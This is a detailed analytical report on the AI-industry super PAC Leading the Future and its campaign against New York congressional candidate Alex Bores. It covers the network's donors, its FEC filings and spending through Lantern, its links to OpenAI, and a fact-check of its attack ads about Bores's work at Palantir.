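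Fairshake had little interest in persuading anyone about crypto itself. A former employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and one of Fairshake's main donors, told The New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection". Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quoted the remark in its summary of his investigation. LTF began differently, by attacking the RAISE Act, but its second advertisement moved on to Bores's work at Palantir. Vlasto defended the choice, saying that the subject was potent in a Democratic primary and that LTF would run whichever campaign was most effective.

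Vlasto is also the clearest link between the two groups, since he was Fairshake's spokesman and adviser before he became co-leader of LTF. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to both. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is a less direct link. He sits on the board of Coinbase, whose chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, credited him with helping to "flip DC on its head" for crypto, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for policies that would suit the industry.

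That does not establish that Lehane or OpenAI helped choose Bores. OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct LTF, and has no part in the support its president, Greg Brockman, gives the group in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of LTF's operatives described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Larsen's reference to threats by OpenAI therefore goes further than the evidence, though the company's links to LTF are close enough to explain why he made it.

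The Fairshake model is good evidence of how LTF meant to work, but LTF could have used it against almost any prominent supporter of AI regulation. The model also fitted AI less well than crypto. Bores told Scola that few people outside the crypto industry think about crypto, whereas "everybody is thinking about AI". Carson said the crypto fight had lacked a "countervailing voice". He set out to provide one by co-founding Public First the same month LTF named Bores.

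### An early win in a crowded primary

Bores may also have looked easy to beat. A person familiar with political spending in the AI industry described the plan to Scola as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". Any one candidate in a field that size was more likely to lose than to win, and LTF could take credit for the loss. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The June primary would also give LTF a result more than four months before the general election, in a district full of journalists.

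The order of events suggests that LTF came to New York for other reasons and took up the race when the opportunity arose. LTF listed New York among its first four states in August, before Nadler announced his retirement and before Bores entered the race. According to Scola, LTF picked states where legislators were writing bills to restrain AI. Bores, who wrote one of those bills, then ran for the seat Nadler was leaving.

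In other ways, NY-12 was a poor place for an easy win. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that such a liberal district was an odd choice for groups friendly to Trump. Bores could describe LTF's donors to Democratic voters as Trump supporters, and the attention helped him stand out from the other candidates. LTF also spent more than an easy win should have required. It had spent about $1.3 million by mid-February, and its final total was more than six times that amount.

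## How Leading the Future raised and spent its money

LTF's central super PAC collected money from donors and passed it to affiliates, but bought none of the advertisements against Bores itself. One affiliate, Think Big, sent all of its advertising money to the company Lantern Production Consultants. FEC filings show who gave the money, when LTF passed it on and how much Think Big spent against Bores, but not which firms made the advertisements or sold the space for them.

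### The network and its leaders

LTF registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and then added an affiliate for each party. American Mission, which supports Republicans, registered on 20 August, and Think Big, which works in Democratic races, registered on 15 October. This lets the same donors support Republicans in one state and Democrats in another. The network also includes the nonprofit Build American AI and a state committee, American Mission Florida, to which LTF gave $3 million in March 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, lists one more super PAC, Building the Future. It supports candidates who favor data centers and did not begin advertising until October 2026.

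Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead LTF. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign, and his firm, Targeted Victory, has the Republican National Committee as a client (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Vlasto is also Think Big's treasurer, so his name is on its reports on the campaign against Bores. In June 2026, LTF spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions about candidates, policy and operations.

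### The donors

Nearly all the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The table covers outside gifts to Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission through March 2026. Most entries come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 and from its next report, for January to March 2026.

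| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z Capital Management, for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | LTF | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
| Perplex AI Inc. | LTF | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 |
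| a16z Capital Management, for Andreessen and Horowitz | LTF | $25 million | 11 February 2026 |

These gifts add up to $75.85 million, and a16z and the Brockmans gave about 99 percent of it.

The a16z money is easy to count twice because LTF's reports list each $25 million payment from the firm's management company again as $12.5 million from each founder. Campaign Legal Center counted it twice in a complaint it filed in May 2026, which lists $50 million from the firm and another $50 million from the two founders. Its total for LTF's donors is therefore just over $125 million, when the correct figure is $75.1 million. LTF also claims to have raised $125 million in 2025, but the match is a coincidence and the complaint is not independent confirmation of that claim.

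Perplexity, an AI search company, is a government contractor, and contractors may not spend money on federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Perplexity's gift to Leading the Future came from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, and LTF's advertisements criticized Bores for working there. The reported gift from Lonsdale Enterprises, which he appears to control, went to the Republican affiliate, so the filings do not show him paying for the advertisements against Bores.

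Conway, the venture capitalist who founded SV Angel, did pay for the first of them. Think Big paid Lantern $118,350 for digital advertising on 10 December 2025. Conway's $500,000 was the only contribution Think Big had received by then, and LTF's first transfer came five days later. Conway gave the money four weeks before LTF announced that it would target Bores, and he may not have known whom Think Big would attack.

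### From a donor to an advertisement

LTF received $25 million from the Brockmans in September 2025. It had to report their names, the sums and the date, and to ask for their employers. LTF did not file the report, which lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's president and co-founder, until 30 January 2026, more than ten weeks after it had named Bores as its target. Until then, voters knew that Brockman supported LTF, because he was one of the backers named at its launch, but not how much he had given.

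LTF then moved money to Think Big, sending $5 million on 15 December and another $5 million on 24 February. Both committees report such transfers. By mid-October 2026, LTF had supplied $24.5 million of the $25.03 million Think Big had raised, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). LTF pools its donations, so nobody can trace a particular advertisement to a particular donor, but the Brockmans had given a third of the money.

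Think Big had to notify the FEC within a day or two of paying for an advertisement, so the public could follow its spending against Bores almost as it happened. On 14 February 2026, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed two payments to Lantern, of $113,611 and $11,111, for digital advertising about Bores, and a running total of $1,217,294 for the year.

Think Big has reported its payments to Lantern but not who designed the advertisements, printed the mailers or bought the airtime. LTF's central committee gave more detail about its own, much smaller costs, and reported paying Schoen Survey Research $89,000 for polling in October 2025. Think Big spent about $600,000 on polling in the first three months of 2026 and named only Lantern as the recipient.

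Even less is public about money that goes to Build American AI, because it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. According to NOTUS (2026), its issue advertisements can discuss a candidate if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", and it then has to file only an annual tax return with the total it raised. In its filings up to March 2026, LTF reported one gift to Build American AI, of $500,000 on 9 October 2025, but NOTUS gave the figure as $5 million.

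### Why the totals differ

LTF has announced three fundraising totals. They cover the whole network, including Build American AI, and are much higher than the super PACs' reported receipts.

| Announcement | LTF's total | Super PACs' receipts from donors by then | Super PACs' cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over $100 million | $25.1 million | Not reported |
| January 2026 | $125 million | $50.9 million | About $50 million |
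| April 2026 | Over $140 million | $75.9 million | $51.1 million in LTF's account alone |

The network's first total, the "$100 million" that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 26 August 2025, was mostly pledges. By then, LTF had received only the first payments from a16z and Perplexity, on 22 August.

The second figure probably included pledges too, although LTF described it as money raised. In January, LTF said the network had begun the year with $70 million in cash. If the network had received $125 million, it must have spent $55 million by New Year. The three super PACs had spent about $1 million between them, apart from the gift to Build American AI, so the nonprofit would have had to spend the other $54 million. The large campaign it is known to have run with LTF that year, for federal preemption of state AI laws, was a $10 million campaign, according to Transformer.

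LTF's next announcement also suggests that it had counted pledges. Its announced total rose by roughly $15 million between January and April, but a16z alone gave $25 million in that time, so the January figure probably already included some of that gift.

Pledges cannot explain the whole gap, however. The super PACs held only about $50 million of the $70 million in cash, so the other roughly $20 million was presumably in Build American AI's account. LTF had reported giving the nonprofit only $500,000. If LTF's cash figure was accurate, Build American AI must have had other large donors.

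Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) reports that LTF had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, while Citation Needed reports $75.1 million. The tracker's total is higher because it includes about $436,000 in bank interest.

For the race in NY-12, the super PACs' $75.85 million is a better measure of LTF's resources than the $140 million it announced. LTF's spending against Bores equaled about 11 percent of the $75.85 million.

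### The spending against Bores

Think Big spent slowly at first, starting with $118,350 for digital advertising in December 2025. In January and February it added cable advertisements, direct mail and text messages.

| Date | Total spent against Bores |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.12 million |
| 14 February 2026 | $1.34 million |
| 2 March 2026 | $1.95 million |
| 27 March 2026 | $2.42 million |
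| Early June 2026 | $4.17 million |
| Mid-June 2026 | $7.6 million |
| Final | $8.16 million |

The total had hardly changed by early May, when Campaign Legal Center put it at just over $2.4 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million in early June, so about half of the money was spent in the last three weeks of the campaign, when many people were deciding how to vote or voting early. For most of the campaign, LTF had therefore spent much less than it had threatened to.

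LTF had pledged to spend at least $10 million against Bores, but its reported independent expenditures fell $1.84 million short. Its actual spending may have been closer to the pledge, because independent expenditures do not include all campaign spending. By the end of March, Think Big had paid Lantern another $1.5 million that it did not report as independent expenditures, including payments for polls, research and $600,000 of texting services. It did not say which races the payments were for, and it gave no purpose for one payment of $13,500. Think Big was also supporting two candidates in Illinois at the time, so only part of the $1.5 million can have gone toward defeating Bores.

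Think Big's spending against Bores made up 43 percent of the $18.79 million in independent expenditures it had reported by 1 December 2026. Its next largest sum was $1.43 million in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Citation Needed counts spending by LTF's affiliates in 50 races, and Bores was the only candidate they opposed. In the other races they only supported candidates. This fits the view that LTF wanted to make an example of him, though opposing many candidates would have sent a stronger warning to other politicians.

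### The complaint about Lantern

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they were paying. Think Big had sent $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its total spending, to one company, Lantern. American Mission had sent a similar share to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center called the two companies "payment clearinghouses" for other firms that did the work.

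Lantern and Summit Ridge were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Lantern's address is a rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada, and Summit Ridge's is a mail center in nearby Reno. Neither company had a website. Lantern had no known client except Think Big, and Summit Ridge worked only for American Mission and its Florida offshoot. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, texting and several kinds of consulting, services that campaigns usually buy from different specialists.

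Federal law requires a super PAC to report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. It does not usually have to list the subcontractors its vendors hire. That exception comes from a 1983 FEC opinion about a media firm hired by Walter Mondale's campaign. The FEC allowed it because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. In later cases, the FEC held that campaigns must report the final recipient if a vendor is not independent or only passes money along. One Senate candidate, Woody Jenkins, admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide his use of a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

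Lantern apparently had no other clients. The evidence on whether it was independent is weaker, because no public record shows who owns it or whether it has employees. The matching registration dates suggest that people connected to LTF set up both companies, but do not prove it. Even a new company could be a real contractor that hires specialists and supervises their work.

Many of the payments in the complaint's appendix are round numbers with a small extra charge, such as $20,025 for consulting and $266,025 for polling, and one is a $25 "payment processing fee". The complaint does not discuss this pattern, which is consistent with Lantern forwarding other companies' bills and adding the cost of a bank transfer. But a real contractor could bill its client in the same way.

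Even with better evidence, the complaint might fail. In 2022, three commissioners explained their votes to dismiss a similar case about MAGA PAC. They argued that a committee has to report whom its vendor paid only when the vendor merely passes the money on. Under that test, Think Big could defend itself by showing that Lantern did some of the work itself. Campaign Legal Center considers the test legally wrong and sued over the dismissal.

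The missing names matter partly because super PACs are banned from coordinating with candidates, and one way to coordinate is through a consultant who works for both. Nobody outside LTF could check whether the firms that worked against Bores also worked for one of his opponents, though there is no evidence that any did. In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, its lawyer Saurav Ghosh suggested more ordinary reasons for the secrecy. Vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for helping opponents of AI regulation. They may also have worried about working for a network that supports both parties, because politicians expect consultants to choose one.

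LTF does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly. The FEC has not announced a decision, and it had too few commissioners to open an investigation when the complaint arrived. Think Big kept paying Lantern and still listed it as the payee in a notice filed on 21 August. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, reports that LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the article, notes that LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

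### Whether OpenAI funded the network

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI denied funding LTF, described the Brockmans' support as personal, and said it did not "have visibility into their operations". OpenAI employees had been asking for such a statement. One told Transformer that at a tense meeting in May, staff had pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links to LTF. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and that he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF.

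Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, was the LTF operative whom Transformer quoted later in June contradicting the company. He had texted on 3 May that he was "funded by four separate entities" and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the leaders divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run LTF, which funds his group.

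Hunt denied that LTF or any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

The FEC filings support OpenAI's account but cannot settle the dispute. They list no gift from the company to LTF, and the Brockmans gave as individuals, whereas Andreessen Horowitz paid from the firm's management company and attributed the money to its founders. But Leamer was talking about a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so the public has only his messages and the denials as evidence on that point.

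Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. His second message makes this more plausible, because he said his money came through LTF, and the Brockmans were among LTF's largest donors. The spokesperson's denial would then be accurate, even though some of the couple's money could have reached Build American AI through LTF. But Leamer, who was in a good position to know, called his funders "corporate" and said they had a say. His messages are reason to doubt that OpenAI and LTF were as separate as the company claimed, but they do not prove that OpenAI paid.

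Lehane's role is better established. OpenAI told Transformer that LTF's founders consulted him while setting it up and that he was not currently involved. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead LTF, and neither organization denied this when asked. The Tech Oversight Project called LTF Lehane's "brainchild" and argued that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's strategist and funded by its president must be doing the company's bidding. But by then Lehane was criticizing LTF in interviews, saying that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

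LTF's positions also moved closer to OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, and said that the bill, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for federal law. Build American AI then endorsed the Illinois bill, and LTF endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer saw this as a possible sign of OpenAI's influence, but LTF had other reasons to change its position, since it was spending millions in a Democratic primary where all the leading candidates wanted to regulate AI. Andreessen Horowitz, LTF's largest donor, shifted less. It had long opposed state AI laws, and another group it backed, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both the Illinois bill and the RAISE Act.

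## The attack advertisements and Bores's record at Palantir

By the time LTF endorsed the amended RAISE Act in the spring of 2026, it had been attacking Bores, the law's author, for months, mostly on other subjects. Before any of the advertisements came out, Bores told Nancy Scola for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that he was sure LTF would not "come after me on AI", and pointed to polls in which most people wanted rules for the technology. The first advertisement did attack the RAISE Act, but in the second, six weeks later, Think Big accused him of helping to deport immigrants.

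| Date | Medium | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Digital, 42 seconds | The RAISE Act, effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Late January 2026 | Television and digital, 30 seconds | Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) |
| Early February 2026 | Social media | Donations to Bores from Palantir employees |
| March 2026 | Mail | Bankman-Fried's political spending |
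| June 2026 | Mainly cable and streaming | Whether voters could trust Bores |

### The first advertisement

The December advertisement showed Bores's grim face against the state capitol in Albany, with ominous music. LTF claimed that his bill would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws, hold back innovation, put New Yorkers out of work and leave the public unprotected. The advertisement's last line was "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress", according to a Washington Post extract in the Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025). Bores responded with a video in which he walked down a city street and said, "AI billionaires, go have fun."

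The word "patchwork" was misleading because the bill was a single state's law, and Hochul had already proposed replacing its text with California's. LTF could fairly have predicted that a patchwork would result if many other states passed different laws. The claims about innovation and jobs were unproven. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so LTF needed evidence of what those few companies would do in New York.

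The claim that the bill would not keep people safe was also unproven, and it is hard to reconcile with LTF's later support for the amended law, which dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. If the June bill was too weak to protect people, LTF should have liked the amended version even less. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, attributes LTF's campaign largely to Bores's push for a more aggressive law than the one Hochul signed.

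LTF also used the advertisement to connect Bores with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been a major funder of effective altruism before a jury convicted him of fraud. As evidence, LTF showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. It then showed an image of Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit and asked whether the two men were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids".

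This was misleading. Some guests at a fundraiser belonged to a movement that Bankman-Fried had once funded, but that is not evidence that he shaped the RAISE Act. He was already in prison when Bores introduced the bill.

### The second advertisement and the cease-and-desist letters

Think Big bought time for the second advertisement on a Friday in late January and initially spent $326,000 on it, nearly three times the cost of the December one. The advertisement claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations", and that he was now running from his past. The New York Times column *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026) reports that it also included the line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech", with anxious electronic music and pictures of paramilitaries in the street. The columnist was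 sympathetic to Bores but wrote that, as a voter in the district, she might have had second thoughts about him after seeing it.

Others had used this line of attack before LTF. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reported that the head of Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, was criticizing Bores over his work there. In a neighboring district, an unrelated super PAC was attacking the former city comptroller Brad Lander for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir".

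Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations over the weekend. The campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" and denied that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". It also accused Think Big of buying airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the advertisement before Monday, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

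Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but it can make a station nervous. Broadcasters may not censor a candidate's advertisements, but they may refuse those from a super PAC, and a court can hold them liable for knowingly running a defamatory one. Suing Think Big would have been harder, because a politician has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The Democratic strategist Lupe Todd-Medina, speaking generally, told City & State that campaigns send these letters when they think an opponent has moved from gamesmanship to "outright lying".

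Think Big did not back down, and Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy. He called on Bores to disclose everything he had done at Palantir, including whether ICE had used any product he worked on and how much the company had paid him. Think Big had already told viewers that it knew both answers. Vlasto's demand reads like an attempt to make Bores disprove the accusation, though Vlasto may have had evidence that he chose not to publish.

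### Later advertisements

In early February, LTF posted an ad on social media about Palantir employees donating to Bores. The claim was accurate. The previous October, an X user had asked Bores how much of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day came from people connected to Palantir. He replied that current employees had given $15,200, a little over 1 percent. He did not count former employees. The sum is too small to suggest that he depended on Palantir's staff.

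In March, Think Big returned to Bankman-Fried with a mailer urging voters to "do better than Bores". According to CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, the mailer described more than $100,000 in past support from the FTX founder and alleged that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress". CoinDesk confirmed the amount in state election filings. This connection was more direct than the one in the December advertisement.

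A Think Big spokesperson told CoinDesk that Bores had "raked in" the money, which is misleading because a candidate does not receive money that a super PAC spends independently. Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent it in support of Bores during his first Assembly race in 2022, according to Wieder in *I got crushed*, a June 2026 Los Angeles Times article. The spending may still have mattered, because fewer than 500 votes decided the primary. FTX did not collapse until several months later.

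CoinDesk also found that 196 members of Congress had received support from Bankman-Fried or his executives in the same election cycle. But the super PAC helped only two candidates for state office in New York, Bores and the lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado.

The mailer's claim that friends of Bankman-Fried were funding Bores in 2026 is unproven. Bores raised money from donors connected to AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. Some of these donors therefore belong to a movement that Bankman-Fried once funded, but that does not show that they are his friends.

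In the last weeks of the campaign, LTF concentrated on presenting Bores as untrustworthy. Wieder found that the advertisements still included references to Bankman-Fried and the question of who should be shaping AI safety for children. By then Think Big was relying mostly on cable and streaming, which accounted for about 89 percent of the advertising against Bores that it reported distributing on 9 June.

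*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to Effective Altruism Forum readers, complained that LTF opposed Bores over AI safety but left AI out of its attacks. This was true of the Palantir advertisement, but the December one was mainly about AI, and the subject came up again in June.

### Bores's education and his jobs at Palantir

Bores grew up in Manhattan and graduated from Cornell in 2013 with a degree in industrial relations and economics. At Cornell, he was active in a student group that pressed the university to cut its contracts with Nike over severance pay owed to 1,800 workers in Honduras. He then spent about a year at Cornerstone Research, a firm that prepares economic evidence for lawsuits, and found he liked working with data. He later earned a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning, through Georgia Tech's online program.

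In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), the columnist Ezra Klein asked Bores how someone with that background came to work for Palantir. Bores answered that he had wanted to help government work better, and that in 2014 Palantir seemed to offer a way to do that while protecting privacy. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, used to tell recruits that fascism grows when governments fail their citizens, and that better software could help prevent that failure.

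Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, after four years and four months. West Side Rag, a neighborhood news site, rounded this up to five years. By the time he left, he had been one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government for almost a year and a half.

Bores says his work at Palantir was on the civilian side of the government. His projects included tracking epidemics for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helping the Department of Veterans Affairs staff its hospitals. For the Justice Department, he worked on investigations of banks and of pharmacies that overprescribed opioids. A 2018 patent with his name on it covers a database system. His campaign says the Justice Department used the system to read "loan tapes", the files in which banks record the details of their loans.

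Bores's best evidence against the advertisement, if true, is his account of the Justice Department project. The contract limited the work to three types of case that Palantir and the department both agreed on. In early 2017, Bores met the new Trump administration's officials in charge and asked what they wanted to work on. They named the opioid epidemic, violent crime and civil immigration. Bores told Klein that he accepted the opioid work, accepted the violent crime work on condition that it was not a "dog whistle", and refused the immigration work. He said that he had the authority to refuse as project lead, and that the project did no immigration work while he was there.

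Bores and his campaign are the only public sources for this account, but it is specific enough that the contract or the officials at the meeting could contradict it if it were false.

### Palantir's contract with ICE

ICE was a Palantir customer before Bores joined the company. According to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Human Rights Risks Briefing* (2019), Palantir had contracts worth more than $200 million to run two systems for ICE, one for managing investigations and the other, FALCON, for searching and analyzing data. Both contracts were with Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE division that investigates crimes such as trafficking. A separate division, Enforcement and Removal Operations, handles deportations.

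Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work with the deportation division. But in 2017, The Intercept reported that this division was also using the case management system. Bores told Klein he was never cleared to work on the ICE projects. As far as he knew, Palantir had not built features specifically for deportations but was not stopping the government from using the software for them. He added that he could be wrong about the features.

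Bores described the investigators' original work as something "everyone would support". But the Investor Alliance called them the division responsible for workplace raids, so fighting trafficking was less clearly separate from enforcing immigration law than he suggested.

More than 200 of his colleagues also objected to the work for ICE in a 2018 letter to Karp, according to a summary of *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019). Bores says he raised the matter internally and wanted Palantir to write a ban on deportation work into the contract. When City & State asked how he had objected, he gave no details beyond conversations with colleagues.

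In 2022, Bores said that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" without the safeguards he had recommended. Palantir did not renew the contract until August 2019, five months after he left, for $49.9 million over five years. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had thought the renewal was likely. Bores told Klein that executives had made clear to staff that they would renew without the safeguards, and that he then made plans to leave. These accounts are compatible if Palantir decided well before it signed, though the 2022 version makes his departure sound more immediate than it was. He already had a job lined up at Merlon.ai, which sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. Cass said that he gave up an offer of stock options when he left and refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

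### How the claims about ICE hold up

Klein was a little too generous to Bores when he told his listeners that Bores had worked for Palantir but that the rest of the January advertisement was "not what you might call true".

The amount is almost certainly right. Anyone earning more than about $46,000 a year would have made $200,000 over four years and four months, and a data scientist at Palantir would surely have earned more than that. The connection between his pay and ICE is misleading, because Palantir paid him for other work, although some of the company's revenue came from ICE.

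No public evidence shows that Bores built or sold technology for ICE. Palantir reuses its core software for different customers, so something he worked on could have reached ICE even if he never joined the project. His campaign denies that this happened with the patented database system, but the patent covers only part of his work. To prove its claim, Think Big would need to identify a product that he built and ICE used, and it has not publicly done so.

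The line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech" was the most misleading because it used the present tense, though Bores had left Palantir almost seven years earlier. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried a Washington Post report that named Palantir's ImmigrationOS program, which ICE ordered that year, as a key part of Trump's mass deportation effort. Good evidence shows that Palantir's software has supported deportations, but the advertisement attributed the software to a former employee.

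Bores had talked about Palantir and ICE in interviews since at least 2022, and he cited his reasons for leaving the company as a point in his favor.

Bores did stay at Palantir for about two years after critics began raising public concerns about the ICE contract, and for much of that time he helped lead the company's federal business. A voter who thinks Palantir's staff should have left in 2017 could reasonably hold this against him. Think Big could have made that case accurately in a 30-second advertisement, but it would have been a weaker attack on a candidate who wanted to abolish ICE.

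### Bloomberg's report on why he left

Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), published on 13 February, gave a different account of Bores's departure. Klein put its two main claims to Bores in their April interview. The first was that Palantir's human resources department had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left (five days before, as Klein recalled). The second was that Bores had said in his exit interview that he was leaving because of burnout and too much travel.

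Bores denied that anyone had accused him of sexual harassment or that the company had disciplined him. He said he had repeated a story from a work presentation, in which the marketing staff of a paper-goods manufacturer described how people used its tissues. He said someone who disliked the story went to human resources, who spoke to him once and dropped the matter, with "no file, no letter". He also told Klein that he had started interviewing for other jobs many months before he had an offer. If so, a warning in his last week cannot have made him leave.

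Bores said that he had asked to see the notes on the exit interview and that Bloomberg's reporter told him she did not have them, because executives had only described them to her. He also said that current Palantir employees had confirmed to journalists that he used to object to the ICE work. According to Bores, the company emailed and called him a year after he left to ask him to come back.

Neither side has published a document that would settle why Bores left Palantir. Even if the notes say what Bloomberg's sources claimed, they would be weak evidence against him, since people leaving a job often give a harmless reason to avoid a quarrel. He could also have been both tired of traveling and upset about ICE. The colleagues' recollections support his claim that he objected, but they cannot show how much this influenced his decision to leave. His explanation is plausible and partly corroborated,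 but the claim that ICE was his only or main reason remains unproven.

Bores blamed Palantir executives for the story, saying they resented his criticism of the company and his work on AI regulation. He also called it "another desperate hit" while talking about the super PAC. The executives had an obvious motive, but no public evidence shows that LTF was involved.

### Why an AI group ran on immigration

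The RAISE Act was a poor subject for an attack because it was popular, and advertisements about it risked making voters like Bores more. In a June 2025 poll cited by The New Republic, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. NOTUS cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans favored AI safety even if it slowed the technology down.

ICE was deeply unpopular in the district, and in January it was at the center of the news. By the weekend after the second advertisement began running, federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher had gone there to join the protests. That Monday, *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) described growing criticism of Palantir over a tool that ICE allegedly used to find people to arrest. Voters could see without explanation why a connection to the company might be bad.

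The attack also targeted one of Bores's strengths, his opposition to ICE. Most of the Democratic candidates wanted to abolish the agency, but Bores had been especially outspoken. He had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, and she had suggested that his comments about one of the Minneapolis killings encouraged violence. His statements would look insincere if voters came to believe he had profited from deportations.

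Vlasto's explanation was that LTF would run whatever campaign worked best. But he still raised AI when he answered the cease-and-desist letter. After discussing Palantir, he said Bores wanted to give "Albany bureaucrats" control over AI to please "doomer supporters".

Adam Billen of Encode AI thought LTF used the two advertisements as a pair, the first to tell politicians that regulating AI would make LTF their enemy and the second to show them how much that could hurt. He may be right about the effect, but LTF could have chosen to focus on immigration without such a plan. Wieder found that both AI networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, including those that praised candidates. LTF's spot for Chris Gober in Texas, released alongside the first attack on Bores, did not mention AI either. Both networks seem to have concluded that other subjects won more votes.

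### Lonsdale and the charge of hypocrisy

LTF's choice of subject had an obvious drawback because Joe Lonsdale, one of its founding backers, was a co-founder of Palantir. Klein called this "a pretty strong level of political shamelessness". Bores told Fast Company that "the cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC that is lying to New Yorkers", according to Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*.

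Vlasto's answer was that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, LTF's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The FEC filings support him.

Some of LTF's critics overstated its connection to Palantir. Klein counted Palantir co-founder Lonsdale among the network's largest donors, but Lonsdale's reported gift of $250,000 was about a third of 1 percent of what its super PACs had raised by the end of March. The filings do not support Bores's claim that Lonsdale started the super PAC, and the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum wrongly called it "sponsored by Palantir".

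Vlasto's distinction does not fully answer the charge, because a gift to American Mission left LTF with more to spend elsewhere, including on Think Big. LTF had also named Lonsdale as a backer when it launched. It was accepting support from one of Palantir's founders while attacking Bores for having worked there. Lonsdale's reported gift was more than 16 times the $15,200 that Bores had counted from Palantir's employees on his first day.

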